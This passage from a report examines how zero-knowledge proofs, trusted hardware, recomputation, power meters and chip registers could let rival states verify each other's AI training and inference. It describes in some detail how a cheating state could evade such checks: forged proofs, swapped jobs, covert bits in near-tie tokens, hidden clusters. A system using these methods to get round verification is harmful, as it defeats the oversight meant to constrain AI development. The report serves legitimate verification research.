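On Manifund's funding page *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), one of the preprint's co-authors asked for about $8,000 a month for 4 to 12 months to continue work on the design, and a grant-maker approved the request. The work would focus on theory, including attempts to break the protocols, while a separate team builds prototypes. The first goal is a proof that pre-training stayed below a certain number of operations. The applicant thinks the most likely failure is finding only protocols that are either too expensive or open to attack. In that case the project would map the trade-off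 between cost and security, and might prove that some combinations are impossible.

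## What must rivals trust for a proof to hold, and what does it reveal?

State B can rely on a proof only if it trusts that the mathematics makes forgery practically impossible and that the program checking the proof carries out that mathematics correctly. State A worries that its proofs might reveal more than it agreed to disclose.

### Soundness in bits

Cryptographers often express soundness in bits. A soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, as in the cave, is 40 bits of soundness, and each additional bit halves a cheating prover's chance of success. Solberg's Sable has 103 bits of soundness, about 30 of which come from the puzzle that the prover solves before the openings.

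The number of bits has to be high enough to allow for the private retries that the Fiat–Shamir heuristic makes possible. If A computed 10¹⁸ hashes a second for a year, or about 3 × 10²⁵ in all, its chance of forging a Sable proof would be at most one in 320,000. If A matched the whole Bitcoin network, which computes roughly 10²¹ hashes a second, the limit would rise to one in 320. A would have to build its own machines to do this, because Bitcoin chips compute only one hash function and Sable uses another. Sable's margin is therefore ample against a company but thinner against a state. At 128 bits, which cryptographers commonly aim for, a year of hashing at the Bitcoin network's rate would give a chance of about one in ten billion.

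### Assumptions behind the number

Even the 103 bits depend on unproven assumptions. Sable and FlashProve both need a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. If A could find two sets of weights with the same root, it could let inspectors test one set and then serve the other.

Fiat–Shamir requires a further assumption. Solberg's analysis, like most others, treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealized function that returns a random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. A real hash function is a short public program, so it can only approximate a random oracle. The model has a good record in practice, but researchers have found weaknesses in some uses of Fiat–Shamir.

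Rivals must also trust the hash function. The training design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues uses Poseidon, which cryptographers have studied for a much shorter time than SHA-256. Sable uses BLAKE3 everywhere, including in the recursion Solberg plans. This makes the recursion larger, but Sable depends on only one hash function.

Confidence in an assumption can also fall. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model helped researchers find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use or targets the hash functions in these provers. Still, a state with better AI models than its rival might discover a weakness first and keep it secret.

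### Secret set-ups and quantum computers

Some proof systems also need a secret set-up. zkLLM, for example, gets its short proofs from a commitment based on elliptic-curve pairings. Commitments of this kind usually start from a secret number that someone must destroy.

A small example shows why. Take the polynomial 5 + 2X, whose value at 1 is 7, and let the secret number be 10. The commitment is the polynomial's value at 10, which is 25, in a disguised form that hides both numbers. To prove the value 7, the prover subtracts 7 from the polynomial and divides by X − 1, which gives exactly 2. The verifier then checks that

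$$25 - 7 = 2 \times (10 - 1).$$

The verifier does this on the disguised values, so it never sees the 10. If the prover claims 8 instead, the division leaves a remainder and the prover can't complete the proof. But a prover who knows the 10 only needs a number q such that 17 = q × 9 modulo 101. q = 58 works, because 58 × 9 = 522, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 101.

Anyone who kept the secret number could therefore forge proofs without the verifier noticing. The usual remedy is a ceremony in which many people each mix in a secret of their own. The combined secret stays unknown as long as at least one of them destroys their share. Ethereum, a blockchain, held a ceremony in 2023 that drew more than 140,000 contributions. Two hostile states, A and B, could hold one by themselves. Each could trust the result because it had destroyed its own share, but a third state would have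 to believe that A and B hadn't colluded.

Sable and FlashProve avoid the problem because they commit with hash trees, which need only a public hash function. Some elliptic-curve commitments also avoid it by deriving all their starting points from public data.

Cryptographers expect hash-based proofs to resist quantum computers as well. A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic curves that zkLLM and VeriLoRA use and forge their proofs, although proofs that B had already checked and stored would still be reliable. No comparable attack on hash functions is known. The best general quantum search needs roughly the square root of the number of tries a classical search needs, which would cut Sable's 103 bits of security to about 52. At a million quantum hash computations per second, that search would still take about a century.

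### From theorem to running program

FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code. The formal protocol is written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a mathematical proof. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The faster C++ verifier used for everyday checking has no such proof, but it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test.

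According to Help Net Security, the developers don't promise that the three versions match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper, and the code repository includes a visual tool for this. No part of the prover is formally verified, which matters more to A than to B. A bug in the prover can't make a false claim pass a correct verifier, but it could leave some of A's secret numbers unmasked. B mainly has to worry about bugs in the verifier.

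Lean reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the software B has to trust. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that a Lean check is an important signal, but that code written by an AI model needs further tests first. It also points to a bug in Lean that could have let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and that one version is unlikely to share another's bugs. B could therefore check FlashProve's Lean proofs with more than one version.

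B would also need to look for axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. One false axiom makes every statement provable. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed Lean proofs about SP1, a general-purpose proof system, and found that they relied on four explicit axioms.

It is harder to make sure that a formal theorem means what its readers think it means. Dalal describes this problem in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. He and his colleagues had written thirty pages of new arguments for VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to existing proof systems, and used Claude to translate them into Lean. This exposed an error in their paper, which claimed that one protocol hid its secrets perfectly when it hid them almost perfectly. The difference didn't matter in practice.

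The definitions caused more trouble than the proofs. Claude repeatedly confused statements such as "every lock has a key that opens it" and "one key opens every lock", and that confusion changes the guarantee in a definition of zero knowledge. It also defined dishonest provers who knew less than a real attacker would, which made the soundness claim weaker than it looked. Lean can't catch these mistakes because the proofs of the wrong statements are correct. For a whole protocol, a person may have to review a thousand lines of definitions. Dalal, whom Anthropic lists among FlashProve's developers, recommends writing the definitions by hand and using AI only for the proofs.

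The number of formal proofs is therefore a poor guide to what they cover. *FlashProve-Next* has 28 Lean modules with 696 declarations and no missing steps, and separate verifiers in Rust and Python. The preprint labels each claim as proved, machine-checked, assumed, measured or open. It still lacks a proof that its fastest prover, which produced the headline result of 450 seconds, is zero-knowledge, and it lists this as open. A couldn't safely use that prover without such a proof.

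Formal methods can also check the code itself. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate cryptographic programs from Rust into Lean, where AI models try to prove that the programs match a mathematical specification. In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied formal methods to the encryption library of Signal, a messaging app. The team checked the compiled instructions that the processor executes instead of the source code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

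According to Libnanews' *Signal*, even that proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specification that people have to trust, and it assumes that the lowest-level cryptographic operations are correct. FlashProve's C++ verifier has no code-level proof of either kind. It would be a good candidate for one, because B relies entirely on that program to judge A's proofs.

### What a valid proof gives away

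A zero-knowledge proof hides only what the system treats as secret. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, Infobae reports. Most systems work this way, because the verifier needs the list of operations to know what to check. This reveals nothing new about Llama 4 Maverick, whose design Meta has published. But for a state's best model, the number of layers, the size of the matrices and the number of experts could be valuable secrets.

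*FlashProve-Next* aims to hide all of these, along with the number formats and the type of attention. For now it reveals a dense model's coarse dimensions and leaves hiding the type of architecture to later work.

Even if a system hides the architecture, the length of a proof and the time A takes to make it can reveal the model's approximate size. A could hide this by adding dummy layers up to a public maximum. If it padded a 60-layer model to 100 layers, B would learn only that the model has at most 100, but each proof would take about two-thirds longer.

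Proving time may also leak information about the weights. Anthropic acknowledges this risk but did not address it in the current version of FlashProve. The two states could reduce it by agreeing that A hands over all its proofs together at a fixed hour, so B can't tell how long any of them took.

*FlashProve-Next* sets a stricter goal. The size of a proof, when it arrives and whether it is produced at all must not depend on anything secret. An honest service should fail to produce a proof for at most about one answer in a million. B would still see when A updates its model, because the commitment changes.

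### Why commitments wear out

Every proof opens part of the encoded weights, and the random numbers that A mixed into them hide the weights for only a limited number of openings. Suppose A hides the weight 5 by choosing a random number, 3, and encoding both as the line 5 + 3x. If B sees the value at x = 1, which is 8, the weight could still be anything, because any other weight would also give 8 with a different random number. If B also sees the value at x = 2, which is 11, it can work out both the weight and the random number.

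FlashProve's limit of about 16 million requests comes from the 688,127 batches of 24 that one commitment can serve, according to Solberg. Under the 5% budget from the earlier section on costs, A would make about 6,900 proofs a day, so a commitment would last more than six years. But a request that A proves alone uses up a whole batch, so if A proved every request that way, it would need a new commitment after 99 days.

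Making a new commitment is quick, but A would also have to prove that it contains the same weights as the old one, or have inspectors test the model again. Otherwise A could use the renewal to swap models. *FlashProve-Next* describes a commitment that doesn't need renewing, which would remove this weakness.

Sable is not zero-knowledge, so its commitment starts leaking information about the weights with the first proof. Each value the prover opens is a sum of weights with known multipliers, which gives B one equation. Once B has enough equations, it can solve for the weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. At 6,900 proofs a day, B would have them in about three days.

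A proof without zero knowledge can leak part of the weights, so it is suitable only if they are already public or if A makes so few proofs that it can accept the leak.

Closing the leak might add little proving time. Dalal reports that VEIL adds only about 3% to the prover's work in hash-based systems similar to Sable, but when he wrote this, nobody outside the team had formally reviewed the thirty pages of arguments behind it.

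### Two hostile states

An agreement would have to name a hash function. The United States and China have their own standards, such as SHA-2 and SM3, and each might suspect the other of hiding a weakness in its standard. Such suspicions have a precedent from 2014, when the US standards agency withdrew a random number generator after reports that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it. The two states could use both functions and have A build one hash tree with each. To swap the weights later, A would have to find a single false set that matched both roots. Using both functions would require more hashing and longer proofs.

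B should compile the verifier itself, because a program that A compiled could contain a back door even if its source code was public. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source code. Better still, B could write its own verifier from the published specification. FlashProve's open-source licence allows B to study and modify the existing verifiers. Another verifier written by a second team would catch most accidental errors, unless both teams misread the specification in the same way.

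B should also run the verifier on its own machine, which is easy because the verifier uses no secrets and needs only an ordinary processor. A runs the prover on its own machines and can test each proof before sending it. Neither state has to install the other's software near anything it wants to protect.

If B falsely claimed that a proof had failed, other states could check the file too, but everyone would have to start from the same commitment. Ticong points out that a customer cannot independently identify a model if its commitment comes only from the service being examined. In the two-state case, the inspectors should therefore record the commitment when they evaluate the model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a proof can be valid even if the committed weights are not a serious model.

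### The nuclear warhead precedent

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real nuclear warhead, but detailed measurements would reveal its design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical test in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*.

The owner sends a beam of neutrons through the object onto detectors, where they leave bubbles. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with bubbles. Suppose a genuine warhead would produce 300, 700 and 400 bubbles at three positions. The owner loads 700, 300 and 600, so every detector ends up with about 1,000, and the inspector learns only that the object matches. A fake that produced 500 bubbles at the first position would bring that detector to 1,200.

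A dishonest owner could load the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, one for the object and one for a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which. If the owner has prepared one set for the fake, that set is used on the genuine warhead half the time, and the counts come out wrong. The owner therefore has a one in two chance of escaping detection, the same as the impostor in the cave. The owner also varies the loads at random, so that the scatter in the final counts reveals nothing about the object.

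In 2016, a team that included Glaser and Goldston showed experimentally that non-electronic neutron detectors could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. In 2018, Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian at MIT tested another method, which uses a photon beam and masks the measurement with a foil whose composition the inspector doesn't know. They distinguished stand-ins for warheads from hoaxes, but neither experiment used a real weapon.

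The warhead test requires the two sides to share equipment. The detectors stand next to the secret object and produce the inspector's evidence, so the owner fears hidden sensors and the inspector fears rigged counts. Detectors without electronics make both kinds of tampering harder. With an AI proof, each state can use its own programs and machines. But the warhead test examines the object itself, while a cryptographic proof covers only committed numbers. B needs other evidence to connect those numbers to the chips that serve A's ministries.

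No arms-control treaty appears to have adopted a zero-knowledge warhead test. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Its inspectors counted the warheads on selected missiles and could use radiation detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear, but they never had to verify that a warhead was genuine.

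## What can a valid proof not tell a rival?

A zero-knowledge proof can show that State A carried out a declared computation correctly, but it can't show that A did nothing else. Baker and colleagues therefore split the job of verifying a rule on large-scale AI into four claims:

- A's declared computations took place as declared.
- Those computations comply with the rule.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
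- A has no large groups of undeclared chips.

Proofs can support the first two claims. For the others, State B needs to know how many chips A has and how A has used them over time. A state that wants to cheat will probably do so wherever its rival's checks are weakest, so excellent proofs add little if B can't count the chips.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Suppose A declares 100,000 AI chips and B wants to know what they did for 90 days. The total to account for is

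$$100{,}000 \times 90 \times 24 = 216\ \text{million chip-hours}.$$

If A's proofs explain 92% of this, 17.3 million chip-hours are left. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's figures for training Llama 3.1 405B, which cover 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, or 21.2 million chip-hours. A's unexplained time would be about 80% of that. If A left the same share unexplained in the next quarter, it would have enough hours for the whole run 110 days after the start of the first quarter. To keep the gap below a tenth of such a run, A's proofs would have to explain about 99% of the time.

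Even 99% may be too little, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed falls about threefold each year. At that rate, matching Llama 3.1 two years after its release in 2024 would take a ninth as much, or 2.4 million H100-hours. A's unexplained 8% would then be enough for seven such models, or more if A's chips are faster than H100s.

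The 92% is also optimistic, because some AI chips do ordinary scientific work and other jobs that provers for AI models don't cover. B could check a few of these uses directly. For example, Baker and colleagues note that anyone can quickly verify the output of cryptocurrency mining. They add that B should be suspicious if a major AI company claims to have used $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

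A would prove only a random sample of entries from a committed list of everything its chips did, with longer jobs more likely to be picked. If 3,000 entries all pass, B can be 95% confident that false entries make up less than 0.1% of the listed time, or about 200,000 chip-hours. The 17.3 million chip-hours with no provable entry are a larger problem than false entries.

A proof shows how many operations A did but not how long they took, so it is hard to convert into hours. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format. At that speed, the Llama run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would have needed 10.7 million chip-hours, about half of what the run took. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The Llama run also stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours.

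A can't prove that its chips were waiting. If B counts only full-speed hours, about half of an honest developer's time will look suspicious. If B accepts whatever duration A declares, A can exaggerate. Overstating the length of a Llama-sized run by 10% would free 2.1 million chip-hours for other work. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how fast a declared job should run on a given cluster and treating an unnecessarily slow one as a warning sign, but they list this modelling as an unsolved research problem.

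Generating the proofs also takes chip time. If A used 5% of its chip-hours for this, that would be 10.8 million chip-hours. B can count the proofs it receives, but it doesn't know how fast A's prover is. If A secretly had a prover twice as fast as the one it declared, it would have 5.4 million chip-hours to spare.

Small gaps can also add up. A could combine unexplained hours on its declared chips with a modest hidden cluster, and neither might be large enough to break the limit alone. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, for instance allowing each kind of gap only half of the total that would count as a violation.

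### Why a proof has no date or place

A proof concerns only numbers, such as a set of weights, a question and an answer, so it doesn't show a rival whether A did the computation in March in a declared data centre or in September in a hidden one.

This would allow A to reuse old work. If A trained a permitted model last year and kept all the records, it could present that run as this quarter's work, with valid proofs, while its declared chips trained a forbidden model.

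To prevent this, B can make A show that the computation happened between two dates. On 1 March, B sends A a random number that A must use to set the order of the training data. A can't have done the run earlier, because nobody knew the number. On 30 May, A publishes a commitment to the final weights, so it must have chosen those weights by then. The period becomes narrower if B sends a new number and A publishes a new commitment every day. For single answers, B's number could determine the model's random choices, as in Solberg's Sable system.

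The dates still don't show which machines did the work, so A could swap jobs between them. Answering a question takes only a few chips, so A could answer its ministries' questions on small hidden clusters scattered around the country while its large declared cluster, whose chips can exchange data quickly, trained the forbidden model. Every proof would be valid and on time. If B knew about every chip, swapping wouldn't matter, because it doesn't give A any more computing in total. But if A has hidden chips, swapping lets it use them to free the declared cluster for training, even if the hidden chips are too scattered to train a large model themselves.

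B needs physical evidence to rule this out, such as data from the network taps in the sampled training design. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, reports from trusted hardware inside a rival's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state, and outside measurements are more likely to resist some kinds of manipulation.

The workshop also discussed a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND, a US research institute, to test the chips' memory. In the basic form of such a test, B sends enough random data to fill a chip's memory, then immediately asks for a hash of all of it in an order that B has only just chosen. If the chip had kept part of a secret model in memory, it wouldn't have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing data from elsewhere would take too long. A fast, correct answer shows that the memory held nothing else at that moment, but not what the chip was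 doing an hour earlier.

### After cooperation breaks down

Suppose A publishes its commitments in the spring, the two states expel each other's inspectors in September, and in November B accuses A of having broken the training limit in April. A can still make a proof about April and send the file by any channel, and B can check it at home. Inspection treaties don't have this advantage. On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired.

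A can produce a late proof only if it published its commitments in time and kept the weights, training data, logs and random numbers needed to open them. The random numbers hide the weights inside the commitment, and if A loses these numbers, it can't open the commitment, even with the right weights.

Logs of answers take up little space. Ten million requests a day, at 1,024 tokens each and four bytes per token, produce 41 GB of logs daily, or 3.7 TB over 90 days. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping such data for a month costs about 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model. Training records are far larger because they include many copies of the weights.

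Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage costs, since the logs may contain medical details or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could delete usage data after a short period, perhaps days, which would protect users but destroy the evidence for a late proof. Another of their suggestions suits late proofs better. B picks a random sample using only the hashes of the entries, and A keeps only the sampled entries. B would have to pick the sample while the two sides were still cooperating.

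A hostile B could also obstruct the process. In the sampled training design, A can't complete its proof until B reveals the secret seed, so B could withhold the seed and then complain that A never proved anything. Taking the seed from a public source of random numbers that neither state controls would solve this, as long as the numbers appear only after A has committed to its record.

Even when a late proof works, it can verify only past computation. Once B can no longer observe A's data centres, B again has to worry that A will use its declared chips for undisclosed training. At full availability, 100,000 H100s provide the GPU-hours for a Llama-sized training run in nine days.

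If A stops answering challenges, the proofs it has already delivered remain valid, but B can't check anything newer. If A destroys its records, it can't later prove its innocence, even if it did nothing wrong. B can't easily tell whether A is hiding a violation, protecting a military secret or retaliating for something unrelated.

Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation does, and also make the refusal itself a breach. How strongly a refusal suggests cheating depends on how often an honest state would refuse. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is cheating, and that a cheater would always refuse. If an honest state would refuse only 2% of the time, a refusal raises B's estimate to 85%. If relations are so bad that an honest state would refuse 80% of the time, it raises the estimate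 only to 12%. Refusals are therefore the weakest evidence when the two sides are most hostile, which is also when B is most likely to see them.

Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. B could ask for clarification, investigate a particular site or group of employees more closely, demand more intrusive checks, ask A to switch off some of its clusters temporarily, or impose partial penalties. Most of these need A's consent. After a breakdown, B would have to rely mainly on penalties and its own intelligence agencies. A proof would be one of the few clarifications that A could offer without letting anyone in.

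### Looking for undeclared chips

A rival can defeat the accounting with relatively few hidden chips. Running 10,000 H100s for 90 days provides 21.6 million chip-hours, slightly more than the Llama figure. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, which makes 10,000 chips 0.5 to 0.7% of the total. B could therefore locate 99% of the chips and still miss enough for a large run.

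Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced chips. Each country would declare which data centres hold AI chips and keep a register of the chips' owners and locations. Inspectors would then check a random sample, and cameras and guarded exits would stop anyone from removing chips between visits.

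The sample can be small. If A had moved 10,000 of its 100,000 registered chips elsewhere, an inspector who asked to see 44 chips at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip. This works only if each chip has an identifier that A can't easily copy, and it can't detect chips that were never registered.

That is the main weakness of the plan, since millions of AI chips already exist and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. They hope that sales records, self-reporting and political pressure would bring a significant share of these chips into the register. Inspectors can start with today's technology, but governments may not want to let them in. It is also unclear which chips to register. According to Baker and colleagues, anyone can buy high-end gaming chips, and 100 of them have the same theoretical computing power as 33 H100s.

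Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. A could delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but it couldn't make the signal faster. But if A extracted the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies, another device could answer in its place. H100s already have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could withstand a determined state, and they expect a secure version to take at least two years.

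Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about finding hidden data centres from the outside. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. Twenty such clusters could train a model together, and Scher and Thiergart think a state would pay 30% more to do this. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after five years the same computing would need only about 0.6 megawatts. Searching for buildings might still work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

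Teague and colleagues studied the sea floor in detail as one possible hiding place. They considered a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and fill 75 to 100 sealed capsules. Its waste heat would be very hard to spot from space, because at a depth of 35 metres an ordinary coastal current would dilute it until the surface warmed by less than its temperature naturally varies.

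Listening would work slightly better. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a sensor would need to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them, which would usually put it inside the other state's territorial waters. Wind farms and ships' generators make the same sound, so B would still need a sonar survey to identify the source.

B would have a better chance of detecting the cluster during construction. Only about 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables it would need, and satellites can follow them. Large training runs also need constant hands-on maintenance, so repairs would create traffic at sea. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it much easier to hide chips in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention. Scher and Thiergart expect satellites to struggle to tell data centres from other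 industrial buildings, and think a whistleblower is one of the more likely ways a secret site would be discovered.

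## How do proofs compare with other ways of checking?

State B has alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs for checking State A's declared chips. The chips can sign reports on their own software, a cluster that both states control can repeat some of the work, and meters can record how much power the chips use. Most of these methods need much less computing than a proof, but they require B to trust more people and machines, or A to reveal more.

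### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment depends on a secret key inside the chip. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, then signs the final hash with the key. If the two states have agreed on a program, B compares the signed hash with that program's hash. If they match, B knows which program is running, provided that nobody has copied the key or tampered with the chip.

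Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a system that would protect Claude's weights and its users' data in this way. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a small program called the loader. A separate computer releases the decryption key only after checking the loader's signed hash. Some AI chips don't fully support the protection yet, so Anthropic relies on its cloud providers to guard the buildings and part of the software. B couldn't rely on the operator like this, because A runs the data centre.

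The chip runs the model and only has to hash, encrypt and sign, so A could cover every answer with little extra computation. The method can also protect both states' secrets. In the test-score protocol of Liang and colleagues, the developer has to see the auditor's questions to make the proof. With a trusted execution environment, B could send encrypted questions to the machine, which would hold A's weights, decrypt the questions and release only the score. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that works on confidential auditing.

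However, B has to trust the companies that designed and manufactured the chip and whoever manages its keys. China would have to trust an American chip, or the United States would have to trust a Chinese one. B could take apart a random sample of chips and scan each layer, but it would need the secret design to compare the scans against, and modern chips have up to 100 layers.

This kind of hardware also has a mixed security record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of a security module in 2020, despite its high security certification. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

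*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. A would have years to attempt such attacks because the chips would be in its own buildings. The same account describes these versions as generally unsuitable for the largest frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### Recomputing a sample

B could also ask to have some of the work rerun. B can't do this at home without A's weights, so Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" that both states guard. B supplies and operates the chips inside. A controls the outer room, blocks radio signals, searches the staff as they leave, and lets out only a short result, such as "match" or "no match".

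Rerunning an answer takes about as much computing as producing it, which is far less than proving it takes. In the earlier example, A answers ten million requests a day and spends an extra 5% of its inference computing on checks. That would be enough to prove one answer in 1,440 or to rerun one in 20, which is 500,000 a day. If A used a different model for one answer in 100,000, B would have a better than 99% chance of catching it on the first day with reruns, compared with about 7% with proofs.

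The method also works for jobs that provers for AI models don't cover, such as physics simulations. The cluster can rerun a simulation from one saved state and check that it reaches the next.

A cluster of this kind needs repeatable results, and Cankaya's experiments suggest that good records are enough to make inference repeatable. It also needs chips that B trusts. If A's model runs only on Chinese chips, an American verifier might suspect that they contain a back door that makes false results match. Cankaya's program avoids this problem by emulating a GPU on ordinary processors. But an expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating AI chips takes roughly 10,000 times as much computing as running them. At that ratio, the 5% budget would be enough to check only 50 answers a day by emulation, compared with about 6,900 by proof.

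Recomputation takes the least work when A deploys an integer version of the model, because B can then run it on any chips it chooses and get exactly the same result.

To check training, the cluster would rerun random stretches between two saved copies of the weights. A dishonest developer could submit "training" code that reads the next set of weights from a file disguised as training data. The rerun would then match even though no training happened. Baker and colleagues list possible defences, such as random starting weights, a random order of examples, and a test of whether the model remembers the data it saw most recently. These defences have had only limited testing, and other attacks may exist. A proof can rule out this trick if the public statement fixes the training rule.

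### Statistical checks

A statistical check, such as TOPLOC or DiFR, accepts small differences, so it can work even when the verifier doesn't know every detail of the prover's set-up. The verifier still has to run at least part of the model, so it needs the same protected cluster.

Experiments by Pal and colleagues show why a tolerance can work. They gave small Llama and Qwen models three-token sequences, recorded the scores for every possible next token, and compared runs by adding up the absolute differences between the scores. The total was at most 11 when the same model ran with different batch sizes. It was at least 3,499 for an 8-bit version and at least 471 for a version fine-tuned for a single step on one example. A limit of 15 to 20 would therefore separate honest runs from all the substitutes they tried.

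They also turned this into a protocol for customers who send encrypted prompts. The customer hides three test tokens in the prompt and later compares their scores with a list that a trusted party computed in advance. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test. On a model with 7 billion weights, a variant was about 15 times as fast as the best proof system they compared it with, though proofs have become much faster since. The protocol assumes public weights, so it doesn't suit A. A provider can also skip one random token of a 100-token prompt and still pass 97% of the time.

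Any tolerance leaves room for hidden activity. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit how much secret information a dishonest operator sends out in its answers, but can't stop it entirely. If one token in a hundred is a near tie, and the check has to accept either choice, A can hide one bit in every hundred tokens. Ten million replies a day of 200 tokens each would carry 2.5 megabytes, enough to send out the results of some undeclared work. Exact recomputation closes this channel if it also covers the random choice of tokens.

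### Opening part of the computation

Some cryptographic methods save time by having the prover commit to the whole computation and then reveal or prove only a part of it.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the verifier follows a random path from the output back to the input. In the small matrix product from the section on single answers, for example, 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. The prover opens the 22, the inputs 1 and 2, and the weights 6 and 8, and the verifier repeats the calculation. The verifier then picks one of the inputs, say the 2, checks in the same way how the previous layer produced it, and continues back through the layers until it reaches the question.

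Picking unconnected numbers to check would be simpler, but a random check in an early layer would often miss a false model. In the paper's experiments, false models usually differed from the true one only in the later layers.

This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The protocol aims to detect a model that behaves very differently from the declared one. Tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B found no way to forge a passing record, but the claim that forgery is hard is a conjecture. The method suits companies that answer many questions and face penalties if they are caught cheating, but a state that wants to alter one important answer can put more effort into a forgery.

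The protocol also isn't zero-knowledge. In a model with 64 layers and 5,120 inputs per number, one path reveals at least 330,000 weights. After about 100,000 paths, A would have opened as many weights as Qwen2.5-32B contains, counting repeats.

*Seal, Then Sample* keeps the full mathematical check but applies it to only a few pieces of the model. In its test on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama-2, the prover committed to 163 pieces, then proved the first, the last and three chosen at random from the rest. The proof was 4.34 MiB and took 21 minutes to make and 46 seconds to check. If one of the other 161 pieces is false, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance (1.9%) of picking it. The verifier would need 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of finding it.

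If the random choice of pieces to check comes from a hash of the prover's own commitments, the prover can retry privately until the choice misses every falsified piece. This is far more dangerous than retrying in a full proof. In a test on GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. A prover that had falsified half of the pieces would pass a check of three randomly chosen pieces about once in eight tries, so it would need about a tenth of a second to get a false result accepted. B should therefore supply the random number itself.

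Although this method proves only part of the model, it isn't necessarily faster than newer full proofs. It took 21 minutes, about 14 times as long as Solberg's Sable takes to prove every layer of a model half the size. Some of this gap comes from hardware, because the test ran on ordinary processors and Sable uses a GPU. The prototype also lacks zero knowledge, and its commitments depend on a secret set-up.

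### Power meters and other sensors

Meters outside the chips reveal very little about a model, which makes them easier for A to accept. B would use them to look for undeclared work. If the declared jobs account for only half the power that A's chips used, B has reason to ask what used the rest.

Estimating computing from power use is harder. B would multiply the energy the chips consumed by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, which depends on the job, the temperature, the clock speed and the cooling. Baker and colleagues add that chips may achieve anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed.

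They also describe a trick that exploits differences between servers. Suppose that, for the same power, one server can do either 100 units of job X or 200 of job Y, while another can do 200 of X or 100 of Y. A claims that it did 100 units of X on the first server and 100 of Y on the second, but it actually swapped the jobs and did 200 of each. Every power reading matches the declaration, and A has the declared results plus an equal amount of secret work. B can prevent this by insisting that A assign jobs to servers efficiently.

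More precise readings need more equipment, up to one sensor for each of millions of chips. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would leave larger gaps. Each device also needs a seal that shows tampering. Sensors are useful to B mainly because the evidence doesn't come from A's chips. At the workshop, researchers described early work on recognising broad types of computation from power use without leaking secrets.

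### The six layers

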